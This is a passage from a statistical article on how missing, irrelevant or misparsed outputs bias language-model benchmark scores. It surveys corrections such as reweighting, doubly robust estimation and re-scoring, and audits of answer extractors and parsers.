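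The average shift was about five percentage points, or −0.17 when expressed in standard deviations. (Under the study's formula, a negative score after a one-sided history means a shift away from the answer that had prevailed.)

This figure excludes the 5,965 of 84,088 replies (7.09%) in which the parser found no yes or no. These exclusions were not completely random. The exclusion rate was 9.7% for items judged alone and between 6.3% and 7.4% for items judged after earlier exchanges. It was 28.4% for Qwen3 30B and 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

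Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the most unreadable replies. They often hedged, for example by saying that the verdict depended on something. Models probably hedge most on items where their verdict was uncertain to begin with, and Temkit found an effect about twice as large on those items. The excluded replies may therefore have differed from the rest.

Temkit then filled in the missing replies twice, first to make the effect as small as possible and then to make it as large as possible. The effect was −0.025 in the first case and −0.32 in the second. Its sign stayed the same, but its size could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly double the reported figure. Losing 7% of replies matters this much because the effect is only about five points.

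Temkit considers both extremes implausible, since every missing reply would have to push the result in the same direction. That is fair, and the original estimate lies almost exactly midway between them. But Temkit's main text calls −0.17 the optimistic end, which the numbers don't support.

### Questions that both models answered

Another remedy is to compare models only on questions that both answered relevantly. If Model 2's irrelevant outputs are spread evenly across the hard questions, this leaves 500 easy questions and about 90 hard ones. Each model gets about 477 of these 590 right, or 81%, so the false gap disappears.

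But the shared questions are a different mix from the full test. About 85% of them are easy, compared with 50% of the full test, so 81% is far above the 60% that either model would score on all the questions. Real differences between the models can also shrink. If Model 2 got 40% of hard questions right instead of 30%, it would lead by 5 points on the full test but by only about 1.5 points on the shared questions.

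The shared set also depends on which models take part. If ten models each answered a random 90% of the questions, only about 35% of the questions would have a relevant answer from all ten. Adding an eleventh model would change the scores of the first ten.

This method also doesn't help when answers are missing not at random. For example, Model 1 may answer hard questions only when it is likely to be right, while Model 2 answers most of them regardless. Model 2 will then look worse on the hard questions both models answered, even if the two would be equally accurate if each answered every question.

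### Reweighting by difficulty

Reweighting keeps the original mix of questions. The analyst calculates conditional accuracy separately for each level of difficulty and then averages the results according to each level's share of the full test:

reweighted accuracy = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%

The calculation is the same for both models. Each of Model 1's answers to a hard question effectively counts five times, because 100 answers represent 500 questions. This makes Model 1's estimate less precise, with a standard error of about 2.4 points, compared with 1.3 for Model 2.

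The method assumes that answers are missing at random within each level of difficulty. It also needs difficulty ratings that don't come from the model's own results, such as human ratings or the success rates of other models. It cannot reweight a level that has no relevant answers.

Choe and colleagues state this last requirement more strictly, saying that every question must have some chance of getting an answer. If Model 1 would never answer 400 of the hard questions, no matter how many times it was asked, its other answers are not guaranteed to provide any information about those 400. Running each question several times would help show whether there are questions it never answers.

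Their own method replaces difficulty levels with two estimates for each question: m, the expected score if the model answers, and e, the chance that it answers. The overall estimate is the average over all questions of

m + (a/e) × (s − m)

where s is the actual score and a is 1 if the model answered and 0 if it didn't. The second term corrects errors in m, using the questions with answers. Suppose an analyst wrongly predicts 50% for Model 1 on hard questions, though its real rate is 30%, but correctly puts its chance of answering them at 20%. The correction then averages −20 points over the 500 hard questions and brings the estimate back to 30%. If m is right, errors in e do no harm on average. Statisticians call such a method doubly robust.

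In a simulation with 2,000 inputs, Choe and colleagues compared two classifiers that would score 86% and 74% if they answered everything. On the inputs each one answered, they scored 86% and 81%, so selection shrank the gap from 12 points to 5. When a flexible statistical method estimated m and e, the 95% confidence intervals from the doubly robust method missed the true difference in 5% of runs, the expected rate. Intervals based on m alone missed it in 64% of runs, and those based on e alone in 14%. When simple linear models gave poor estimates of both m and e, even the doubly robust intervals missed it in every run.

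#### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the available answers, without needing difficulty ratings in advance. A model therefore gains little from answering mostly easy questions. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a faster way to make these estimates and tests it on simulated results under all three kinds of missingness.

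When answers were missing completely at random, the estimates became less accurate as the missing share rose towards 80%. The pattern was similar when answers were missing at random, and the new method recovered the ranking of models about as well as the alternatives. When answers were missing not at random, the new method still ranked models and questions well, while mirt, an established program, repeatedly failed to produce estimates.

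The simulations leave out the situation in the two-model example, so these results are less reassuring than they seem. In the missing-at-random test, the chance of a missing answer depended on the model's and question's positions in the table, but the simulation assigned abilities and difficulties without regard to position. Hard questions were therefore no more likely to go unanswered than easy ones.

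In their not-at-random test, Qu and colleagues picked questions at random and hid every model's wrong answers to them. No model's errors were more likely to be hidden than another's, so the ranking was unlikely to change. They also treat safety refusals as completely random, which doesn't fit a judge like Claude Sonnet that refuses often on one task and never on three others.

### Asking again with a repaired prompt

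Asking the unanswered questions again with a clearer prompt produces actual answers, whereas all the methods so far infer the missing answers or put limits on them. In the example, Model 1 would get about 120 of its 400 missing answers right and Model 2 about 15 of its 50, bringing both to 60% accuracy.

This assumes that the new prompt affects only whether the model answers, not how well. An analyst can check this by also resending some questions the model had already answered relevantly. If accuracy on those changes, the prompt has altered more than the relevance rate. For truncated outputs, raising the length limit, as Yang and Hou did, is a better fix because it leaves the prompt's wording unchanged.

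Refusals are harder to interpret. In *JMed48k*, GPT-5 models sometimes returned an empty answer with an explanation when the researchers had removed an image the question relied on. The researchers tested forced guesses separately and left the main scores unchanged, which is sensible because a forced answer to a question with missing information may be right by luck.

### Two-stage models

A two-stage model fits one equation for the chance that an output is valid and another for the chance that a valid output is correct. The two stages correspond to R and C, but they can also account for the experimental condition and the individual question.

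Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, applied this approach to gender stereotypes. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test of how much harder people find it to sort words when the categories are paired against a stereotype. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a word and two pairings, such as "Male + Career" and "Female + Family", and asked each model to reply A or B. A reply was consistent if the chosen pairing contained the word's category.

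The pairings followed the stereotype in congruent trials and went against it in incongruent trials. With 80 words in each of two subject areas, two kinds of trial and three models, there were 960 trials.

The first stage estimated the chance of a valid A or B. The second used only valid replies to estimate the chance of a consistent one. Associative interference is the difference between the two kinds of trial in that second stage:

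ΔP = P(consistent | valid, congruent) − P(consistent | valid, incongruent)

Claude Sonnet-4 showed the strongest interference, at 8.6 percentage points for gender and career (95% interval 2.6 to 17.3) and 2.0 points for gender and science. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures were 1.7 and 0.2 points. GPT-5's were 0.4 and 0.1, and neither was clearly different from zero.

Cohen and Kincaid estimate that all three models gave valid replies more than 98% of the time. But GPT-5's actual rate was 75 out of 80, or 93.8%, in every combination of subject and trial type. This is probably because the estimates describe a typical word, while a few words caused most of the failures. Given the variation between words that the paper reports, a rate of 98.4% for a typical word implies an average of about 94% across all words, so the failures are not completely random.

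Separating the stages stops invalid replies from counting as inconsistent, but it doesn't remove selection effects. The second stage still requires assuming that, for a given word and condition, the missing replies would have resembled the valid ones.

Worst-case bounds on the raw counts show how much each result depends on this assumption. Claude Sonnet-4 gave only one invalid reply in the career trials, which could change its 8.6-point result by little more than a point, so the finding holds whatever the missing answer would have been. GPT-5 gave five invalid replies in each set of 80, so its interference could be anywhere from about −6 to +7 points, and its near-zero result depends on the assumption.

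Some statistical models allow for answers that are missing not at random. A Heckman selection model jointly estimates whether the language model answers and whether its answer is right, allowing unmeasured factors to affect both. It relies on strong assumptions about the form of those factors' influence, and Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong warn that such models can be misspecified.

A pattern-mixture model instead specifies how accurate the missing answers are compared with the relevant ones. An analyst can vary that difference to see when the conclusion changes. Model 1 stays ahead of Model 2's best case only if the accuracy of its missing answers is less than about 41 points below its 80% conditional accuracy, and in the example it is 50 points below.

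## How reliably outputs can be sorted

The calculations so far assume that the class of every output is known. In practice a program or a person has to assign it, and both make mistakes. A parser that misses an answer labels a relevant output irrelevant, and a judge that reads an answer into a rambling text makes the opposite mistake.

### A sorting procedure

1. Save the full output and the reason it ended: the model stopped by itself, it reached the length limit, or a filter or error intervened. The text alone often doesn't show which of these happened.
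2. Run a strict parser that accepts only the requested form, such as "Answer: B".
3. Run a tolerant parser or a model judge over the same outputs. An answer that only the tolerant tool finds is a format failure.
4. Decide whether each output is relevant. Whoever decides, person or model, sees the question and the output but not the reference answer.
5. Grade only the relevant outputs against the reference, which keeps C from exceeding 100%.
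6. Give people all the outputs on which the tools disagreed, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample can reveal mistakes that the tools share.

If a question asks for a letter, the output "George Washington" fails the strict parser but passes the tolerant one. An output that lists further questions instead of answering fails both parsers and the relevance check. An output cut off before its answer also fails all three, but the record from step 1 distinguishes the two cases.

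Relevance is judged before correctness because the reference can bias the relevance decision. If the reference is "George Washington" and the output is "Abraham Lincoln", a judge that sees both may wrongly decide that the output doesn't address the question. This is much less likely with correct answers, since they match the reference. In the first section's example of 200 questions, 40 outputs were irrelevant, 100 were incorrect answers and 60 were correct. If a judge moved 20 of the incorrect answers into the irrelevant class, R would fall from 80% to 70% and C would rise from 37.5% to 42.9%. A would stay at 30%, so the mistake would not show up in the overall score.

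### How parser errors change the three rates

Model 1 in the earlier example gave 480 correct answers, 120 incorrect ones and 400 irrelevant outputs. Suppose a parser misses 10% of its 600 relevant answers. The effect depends on which 60 it misses:

| Missed answers | R | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| 48 correct, 12 incorrect | 54% | 80% | 43.2% |
| 60 correct | 54% | 77.8% | 42% |
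| 60 incorrect | 54% | 88.9% | 48% |

R falls by six points in every case. A falls whenever the parser misses correct answers. C stays at 80% only if the parser misses the same share of correct and incorrect answers. In general, if it finds a share f of the correct answers and a share g of the incorrect ones, then

measured C = C × f / (C × f + (1 − C) × g)

which equals the true C only when f and g are equal (leaving aside the trivial cases where C is 0% or 100%).

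Parsers may often miss a larger share of incorrect answers than of correct ones. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists how often a pattern-matching parser found no answer, by model and test. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, the rate was 0.1% on ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions, and 25.2% on GPQA, which has graduate-level ones. The rate was also higher on GPQA for nearly every other model. If hard questions within one test have the same effect, the parser will miss relatively more incorrect answers, and measured C will be too high. However, some of these outputs really had no answer, so the rates don't measure parser error alone.

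Failure rates also differ between models, which can distort a comparison. In the same table, the smallest EuroLLM model had failure rates from 66% to 99%, while the two larger ones had rates of at most 12%. Nowak and colleagues found that their strictest pattern matched more than 95% of outputs for most models on MMLU-Pro, but only about 70–80% for two DeepSeek models. Using that pattern alone would have given the DeepSeek models a much lower relevance rate, partly because of how they phrase their answers. In the two-model example, if the parser missed 10% of Model 1's answers, right and wrong alike, and none of Model 2's, Model 2's lead on A would grow from 10.5 points to 15.3.

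Tolerant parsers tend to make the opposite mistake. Hariprasad's rule, which takes the first standalone letter from A to D, could read the "A" in "A 54-year-old man" as option A. If a parser found such a letter in 40 of Model 1's 400 irrelevant outputs, and a quarter of those letters were correct by chance, R would rise to 64% and A to 49%, while C would fall to 76.6%.

### What audits of parsers cover

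Question-answering tests long relied on exact match, which gives credit only if the output matches the reference apart from trivial differences. This worked for systems trained to reply in a few words, but *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) showed that it works poorly for models that answer in sentences. Two people judged each of 1,200 answers from four models, agreeing 92.4% of the time, and a third settled disagreements.

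Human judges accepted 961 answers and judged 239 wrong. Exact match rejected 78% of the answers they accepted, and accepted only one of those they judged wrong. It would therefore have put accuracy on this sample at about 18%, compared with 80% by human judgment. Many of the correct answers it rejected were just longer than the reference, such as a full sentence beginning with "yes" where the reference was "yes". GPT-4, acting as a judge, accepted 89% of the correct answers but also 13% of the wrong ones.

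Modern parsers do much better in audits, though the audits don't all test the same thing. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), the first author read outputs that the study's parser had scored as incorrect or found no answer in, and disagreed with its scoring on 17 of 1,280 items (1.3%). Ten of the 17 were among the 253 outputs from TruthfulQA. This kind of audit can find answers that the parser missed but not irrelevant outputs that it scored as correct, because the author read only apparent failures (apart from a random sample of 100 items on one test that used a model judge).

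In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), the parser extracted an answer from 98.7% of 500 sampled responses, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. Of the extraction failures, 47% gave contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in thousands of tokens and 22% were pathological, such as endless repetition. The paper attributes all of these failures to the models and excludes them from accuracy. But under the definitions used here, a buried answer counts as a relevant output that the parser missed.

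Designers will also overestimate a parser's accuracy if they test it on the outputs they used to write its patterns. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025), which tests knowledge of time zones, avoids this. Two people labelled 3,600 responses as correct or incorrect, and the researchers developed their patterns on half and tested them on the other half. The parser was at least 98% accurate for every model.

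Correct/incorrect labels support A more than R, because "incorrect" can mean either a wrong answer or no answer. The same limit applies to the check in *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), where annotators marked whether each of 1,200 generated answers matched the reference. To validate a relevance rate, people need to label relevance directly.

### Extractors compared with human readers

In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had four doctoral students label language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The answers came from eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of a widely used knowledge test. The students read 1,000 outputs, 250 from each of four prompts. They recorded which option each output gave as its answer, or marked the output as having no valid answer. They did not see the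 correct answer or the model's name.

The researchers compared these labels with three automatic methods. One was a parser with 18 patterns. Another was first-token scoring, which picks the most probable option letter and ignores the written output. The last was xFinder, a pair of language models trained to extract answers. The table gives the agreement of each with the human readers, measured by Cohen's kappa:

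κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

| Prompt | Pattern parser | First token | xFinder-Llama | xFinder-Qwen | Human readers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No format rule | 0.907 | 0.747 | 0.958 | 0.948 | 0.982 |
| Reason first, then answer | 0.843 | n/a | 0.897 | 0.903 | 0.970 |
| Fixed answer format | 0.979 | 0.941 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.987 |
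| Worked examples | 0.973 | 0.904 | 0.973 | 0.973 | 1.000 |

With a fixed format, the pattern parser is almost as good as a person. It does worst when models reason before answering. If the four letters are about equally common, a kappa of 0.843 means the parser and the readers agreed on roughly 88% of outputs.

This can reverse a conclusion about prompts. According to the pattern parser, asking Llama-2-7B to reason first lowered its accuracy from 43.1% to 37.7%, compared with the fixed-format prompt. According to xFinder, it raised accuracy slightly, from 43.3% to 43.7%. (The next section covers leaderboards that changed after re-scoring.)

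The human labels also give a relevance rate, R. The readers found a valid answer in 98% of the fixed-format outputs but only 88.4% of those that began with reasoning. Across all prompts, they marked 58 of 1,000 outputs as invalid: 23 contained conflicting answers, 15 hit the 512-token limit, 12 gave an unlisted answer or said that no option was valid, 6 were refusals, and 2 paired a letter with the wrong option's text. The 25 outputs with conflicting or mismatched answers do contain some answer, and counting them as relevant would raise R from 94.2% to 96.7%, a larger change than some differences between models.

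#### First-token scoring

Without a format rule, the first-token method had a kappa of only 0.747, which means it disagreed with the human readers on about one output in five. This disagreement is barely visible in the accuracy figures, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.0% by first token and 67.3% by pattern parser. Two methods with similar accuracy may still assign different answers to many individual outputs, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

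As the first section noted, scoring of this kind can't register irrelevant outputs. It also can't handle a model that reasons before it answers.

### Extractors that answer the question themselves

xFinder receives the question and the options along with the output, so it has what it needs to solve the question instead of reading the answer. Molfese and colleagues tested for this with texts that chose nothing. One listed the options and stated that one of them was correct and easy to identify, without indicating which. On ARC-Challenge, xFinder-Llama still returned a letter for 67.6% of these texts, and 82.3% of those letters were correct. A model that produced only this empty text would have scored about 56%.

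xFinder-Qwen, a much smaller model, made a different error. When the text said "The correct option is" and then listed every option, it returned a letter for 96.9% of the MMLU-Redux questions, but only 23.1% of those letters were correct. That is about what guessing would give, so it was apparently picking a letter without solving the question.

An extractor that solves the questions itself is harder to detect. Suppose it supplies answers for 40 of Model 1's irrelevant outputs and gets 82% of them right. R rises from 60% to 64% and A from 48% to 51.3%, but C hardly changes because the extractor is about as accurate as the model. Some of the accuracy that xFinder seems to recover for models such as Llama-2-7B may likewise come from xFinder answering the questions.

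These texts were artificial, and xFinder's agreement with people on real outputs was high. But in most of the disagreements, xFinder returned an answer where the human readers saw none. Overall agreement can be high despite this fault because irrelevant outputs are rare. In the sample of 1,000, an extractor that never reported a missing answer but made no other mistake would have agreed with the readers 94.2% of the time. A better check of R is the share of outputs people call irrelevant that the tool also labels irrelevant.

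Molfese and colleagues tested this with 1,000 outputs whose reasoning supports one option but whose final answer is another, and 1,000 that argue for several options without choosing one. xFinder-Llama marked 1.9% of the first set and 10.9% of the second as invalid. The second result is stronger evidence of a fault, because no reasonable rule would find an answer in those outputs. For the first set, a rule that takes the final answer is defensible, and it would accept "Africa" from an output whose reasoning supports Europe.

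### Working definitions of relevance

On some of their tasks, Bigoulaeva and colleagues measured instructional accuracy with a judge, GPT-5-nano, that couldn't solve the question because it didn't receive the full question. They gave the judge the general instruction, such as to name an animal's typical colour, and the model's answer, but not the animal. They asked it only whether the answer was the name of a colour.

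However, such a judge can't check whether the answer fits the question. When the task was to give an adjective's antonym, it checked only that the answer was an English adjective in its standard form, so a model that answered "hot" when asked for the opposite of "hot" would pass. The method also needs a preset scope of valid answers for each task, which is practical for a few narrow tasks but laborious for a test with thousands of varied questions.

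*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition. The researchers alter a model's internal activity to make it write about a concept, such as animals, and a judge then scores whether the output still follows the original instruction. A score of 2 means the output clearly attempts the task, 1 means it is related but clearly departs from the instruction, and 0 means it makes no meaningful attempt. The judge ignores factual errors and never penalises truncation. Its main test is whether the text could be the beginning of the requested response.

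"Abraham Lincoln" would therefore score 2 as an answer to the question about the first president, as it should under any definition of relevance. A paragraph of historical background that broke off before naming anyone could also score 2. This is reasonable for testing whether the intervention has pushed the model off its task, but the share of outputs that score 2 would overestimate R.

*MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on visual puzzles about mazes, knots and similar structures, treats unfinished answers the opposite way. The researchers assigned each failure in a sample to the first of seven ordered categories that explained it. The first category, instruction following, covers responses that the parser can't read or that break the answer protocol. It accounted for 33.8% of 560 failures on the reasoning tasks (21.1% for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 46.4% for InternVL3.5-241B).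 Most of InternVL's cases were responses that were cut off before they gave an answer, which the *MAXBENCH* judge could have given full marks.

These are shares of failures, so comparing them with R requires converting them to shares of all outputs. InternVL got 6.5% of the reasoning questions right. If every instruction-following failure lacked an answer, about 43% of its outputs were irrelevant, so R was about 57% and C about 11%. Its overall accuracy was below the 7.9% expected from random guessing, but its conditional accuracy was above it. Gemini got 19.2% right, and on the same assumption its R was about 83% and its C about 23%. These estimates are rough because the sample took 35 failures from each task, regardless of how often the model failed on it.

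Because the categories are applied in a fixed order, if a model misreads a maze and then reaches the length limit before answering, the output is counted only as a missing answer. Raising the limit would turn that failure into a wrong answer, so the number of outputs without a usable answer doesn't show how many would be correct if that problem were fixed.

### Correcting the rates with human labels

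When a parser still makes errors, an analyst can have people label a random sample of outputs and use the labels to correct the rates for the whole test. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) does this with a parser built on the language model Qwen3 30B. Annotators judged whether the parser had extracted the right values. Two people checked 160 of these values, and their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.94, which does not measure the parser's accuracy.

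The paper then applies prediction-powered inference, a method that adds the parser's average error in the human-checked sample to its result for all outputs. In its simplest form:

corrected rate = parser's rate on all outputs + average of (human label − parser label) in the sample

Suppose the parser misses 10% of Model 1's relevant answers, at the same rate for correct and incorrect ones, so that it reports an A of 43.2% and an R of 54%. People check 200 random outputs and find 12 relevant answers that the parser missed, 10 of them correct, and none that it wrongly counted as relevant. The correction adds 5 points to A and 6 to R, giving 48.2% and 60%. Dividing A by R gives a C of about 80%, which matches the true value. The correction to A has a sampling error of about 1.5 points.

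The sample for this correction has to be random. Outputs on which two tools disagree contain far more errors than usual, so applying their error rate to the whole test would overcorrect. An analyst can fix those outputs one by one, but should use a random sample of the remaining outputs to estimate their error rate.

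## Scoring the same outputs twice

Comparing a scorer with human readers shows how often it makes mistakes. To see how much those mistakes change a published result, researchers can score the same outputs with two different scorers. Because the outputs are the same, any difference in the scores comes from the scoring.

A second scorer can raise a score in two ways. It may find answers that the first scorer missed, which raises the relevance rate, R. It may also accept answers that the first scorer found but marked wrong, which raises conditional accuracy, C. Only missed answers can indicate that the model failed to follow instructions, and a scorer may miss an answer even when the model did follow them.

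In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), the prompt told the model to put a source marker after its answer, but the parser treated the marker as part of the answer and scored the response as wrong. Without a hint, 154 of 400 responses counted as correct. With a misleading hint, none of 400 did, so the hint seemed to lower accuracy by 38.5 percentage points. When the researchers deleted the marker and ran the same parser again, all 800 responses were correct. The hint had only made the model include the marker more often.

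### The Open LLM Leaderboard

The largest re-scoring covers 3,751 models, every one ever submitted to a public ranking run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes what went wrong with the original scores on 1,324 hard mathematics problems. Each prompt contained five worked examples, and the model had to end its own solution in the same way, with "Final answer is", the answer, and "I hope it is correct." The old scorer then worked in three steps and could fail at each:

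| Step | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the answer | "So it's 1/9" | The closing sentence was missing, so the scorer found no answer |
| Convert it to a mathematical expression | "The final answer is 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0. I hope it is correct." | The scorer kept only the 0 |
| Compare it with the reference | 1/3 and 0.333333 | The scorer did not allow for rounding |

Only the first step concerns instruction following. In the second example the model wrote the closing sentence and still got no credit.

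A new scorer, Math-Verify, marked 61 more problems correct for the average model, a gain of 4.66 points. The scores of Qwen models more than doubled, and those of DeepSeek models almost tripled. DeepSeek models usually put the final answer inside the typesetting command `\boxed{}`, and the old scorer could not extract it. The top 20 in mathematics changed completely, with Nvidia's AceMath models taking the lead and models derived from Qwen just below them. In the overall ranking, which also covers other tests, the top four stayed in place, but some models rose by 200 places or more.

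Hugging Face doesn't break the 4.66 points down by step, so the share due to missed formats is unknown. The DeepSeek gains came mainly from extraction. But the subjects that gained most were algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), and Hugging Face attributes those gains to better handling of sets and matrices, which is part of conversion and comparison. It also doesn't say whether it reused stored outputs or generated new ones. New outputs would add some random variation, though far too little to triple a score.

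### A 20-point gap between two scorers

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) separates the steps. The analysis began when two scorers gave results about 20 points apart on the same outputs from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The main test was MATH-500, with 500 problems and eight attempts at each. The prompt asked for a last line beginning "Answer:". Three scorers then graded every output:

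- Scorer A looks only for the "Answer:" line and compares the answer with the reference as text, after tidying up the notation.
- Scorer B also accepts a boxed answer, but compares it in the same way.
- Scorer C uses Math-Verify, which checks whether two expressions are mathematically equal.

| Accuracy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.6% | 78.2% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.1% | 71.7% | 94.5% |
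| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.0% | 73.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.1% | 76.7% | 80.0% |

Accepting boxed answers recovers 59.6 points that Qwen3-8B lost to format failures on MATH-500. Checking for mathematical equality adds another 18.2 points, from answers such as 0.5 where the reference is 1/2.

The 20-point gap that prompted the analysis is between scorers B and C, so instruction following explains little of it. Scorer C also has its own extraction rules, which could account for part of the gap. But on AIME, a mathematics contest with whole-number answers, switching from B to C adds only a few points, which suggests that most of the gap on MATH-500 comes from how the scorers compare answers with the reference.

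A looser comparison can also accept answers it should reject. Scorer C accepts x² − 2x + 1 where the reference is (x − 1)². If the problem asked for a factorisation, a model could copy the expression from the question and get full marks.

A looser extraction rule can also give a lower score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) used three rules to score the same set of Qwen3-8B's answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems. Taking the last number in the output gave 90.37% accuracy, and taking the number after a set marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule based on phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%, probably because it picked up intermediate results from the working.

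### When training changes the format

The choice of scorer matters even more when researchers compare a model before and after training, because training can change where the model writes its answer. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* includes a version of Qwen3-8B trained to reason more briefly. With scorer A, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 66.4 points after the training. With scorer B it rose by 7.6 points, and with scorer C it fell by 3.4. The trained model often wrote an "Answer:" line without a box, as the prompt asked, and scorer C missed some of these answers. With a fourth scorer that reads both forms, the loss was less than one point.

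Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this effect in models trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly mathematics. Researchers often cite higher scores on other subjects as evidence that such training transfers. Lyu compared four trained models with their three base models on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points when the outputs were scored with extractors copied from public code, but 4.0 points when the same outputs were scored with Lyu's own extractor, which reads a stated answer in a box or in ordinary text. By this measure, 82% of the apparent gain came from a change of format. The figure was 77% when language models read a sample of the responses.

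The result depends heavily on the extractor. On one pair's answers to ARC-Challenge, two extractors that read only boxed answers showed a gain of 30.6 points, one that also reads letters in the text showed a gain of 1.0, and one that looks for an "Answer:" line showed a loss of 1.8. The result also depends on the models. For a 32-billion-parameter model with a different training recipe, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain, with a wide margin of error. Lyu generated the outputs with new prompts, so the 82% doesn't apply to the gains the models' developers published.

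One of Lyu's pilot tests shows how re-scoring can separate format failures from irrelevant outputs. In 45% of its outputs, a base model given a different prompt stated no answer that Lyu's extractor could read. Format explained only 31% of the gain on that test. Most of the rest came from the trained model stating an answer more often, and a better extractor doesn't remove that rise in R.

These comparisons work only if both scorers grade every model. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) describes a leaderboard that applied a strict rule to boxed answers and a lenient rule to everything else. A model that boxed its answer on 6% of exam questions ranked two places above one that did so on 95%, because the lenient rule graded nearly all of the first model's answers. The leaderboard now ranks by the strict score and shows the lenient one beside it.

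### MedVision: readable but still wrong

Extracting more answers from the same outputs does not necessarily yield more correct ones. *MedVision* (Yao, Zong and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on measurements from medical images, such as tumour length and width. The original parser accepted an answer only inside a pair of answer tags. It rejected 23.0% of 43,938 outputs on the tumour task, and 85% of those from the worst model, Llama-3.2-11B, according to the project's documentation (*LLM-judge output parsing*).

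A language model, Gemma4 31B, then read the outputs again. It received only the text, without the image or the correct measurement. It had to quote the sentence that gave the answer, and a program checked that the output contained the quote, then took the numbers from the quote. The second reading therefore couldn't introduce a number that the original model had not written. It also left the first parser's answers unchanged, so it could only add answers.

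The share of readable outputs on the tumour task rose from 77.0% to 89.7% in the documentation (81.7% to 94.5% in the paper). The order of the models by this share changed too:

| Readable outputs, tumour task | Strict parser | Second reading | Rank of 18, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 14.5% | 97.9% | 18th, 10th |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 16.4% | 99.9% | 17th, 5th |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.5% | 57.5% | 16th, 18th |

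The second reading recovered about 83% of the outputs from each of Llama and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. This raised R by more than 80 points, but A barely moved because nearly all of these format failures were also wrong answers. The MedVision paper reports that, after the second reading, only 0.7% of all Llama outputs and 1.3% of all Qwen outputs had an average error below 10%, so at most about one output in a hundred was both recovered and accurate. MedVision's documentation concludes that almost all of Llama's "failure" was formatting, which is true of its unreadable outputs but not of its measurement errors.

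Average error can get worse when more answers become readable. According to MedVision's *Benchmark pipeline overview*, the average leaves out unreadable outputs, because a missing measurement has no error. In an earlier table on MedVision's project page, Qwen2.5-VL-32B had an average error of about 0.8 metres on the distance task, when the strict parser could read about 11% of its outputs. After the second reading, nearly all outputs were readable, and the average error was 56 metres. A few absurdly large answers probably dominate both averages. But if both tables are based on the same outputs, as their success rates suggest, the earlier average covered only a small and unusually accurate part of them.

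### Answers that never appeared

In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest on linguistics puzzles, light clean-up of the outputs raised GLM-5.2's score from 30.5 to 45.0 and Claude Opus's from 61.0 to 75.1. The clean-up removed superficial problems such as extra item labels, but it couldn't fix empty answers.

Length limits are one common reason for a missing answer, and testing them requires new outputs. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on the same 1,319 mathematics problems with different limits:

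| Limit, in tokens | Outputs that hit the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

An output that hits the token limit may still contain a correct answer. At 256 tokens, only 40.8% of outputs finished but 51.55% were correct, so at least a tenth of all outputs contained a correct answer and then ran on into the limit. An output can also be scored as correct without reaching a final answer. In a separate run, Qwen3-8B spent all 256 tokens on reasoning before answering but still scored 8.4%, presumably because the extractor took some correct numbers from the unfinished working.

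Much higher limits can also run out. In a MedVision pilot with 750 tumour images, Gemini-3.1-Pro had 16,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer together, and about 20% of its responses used them up and came back empty or incomplete. Counting those as failures, 18.1% of its measurements had an error below 10%, compared with 23.7% for Claude Fable 5, which always gave a readable answer. Among Gemini's readable answers the figure is 22.9%, so most of the gap comes from missing answers. (Gemini may have run out of tokens mainly on the harder images, in which case 22.9% is too flattering.)

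### A ranking that reversed

Yang and Hou collected 2,550 outputs from Qwen and DeepSeek models. Their mathematics results show how truncation and scoring errors can distort the same comparison. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of 450 Qwen outputs and 5 of 300 DeepSeek outputs reached the limit without an answer. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens removed the DeepSeek cases. The 49 Qwen cases were spread almost evenly across three models, and Yang and Hou did not try the higher limit on mathematics for any of them.

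At the lower limit, Yang and Hou's rule-based scorer put DeepSeek 7.89 points behind Qwen. They suspected that the scorer was rejecting correct answers, so they gave the suspect answers to a panel of three language models and accepted an answer only if all three judged it correct. After this rescoring, DeepSeek led Qwen by 6.89 points.

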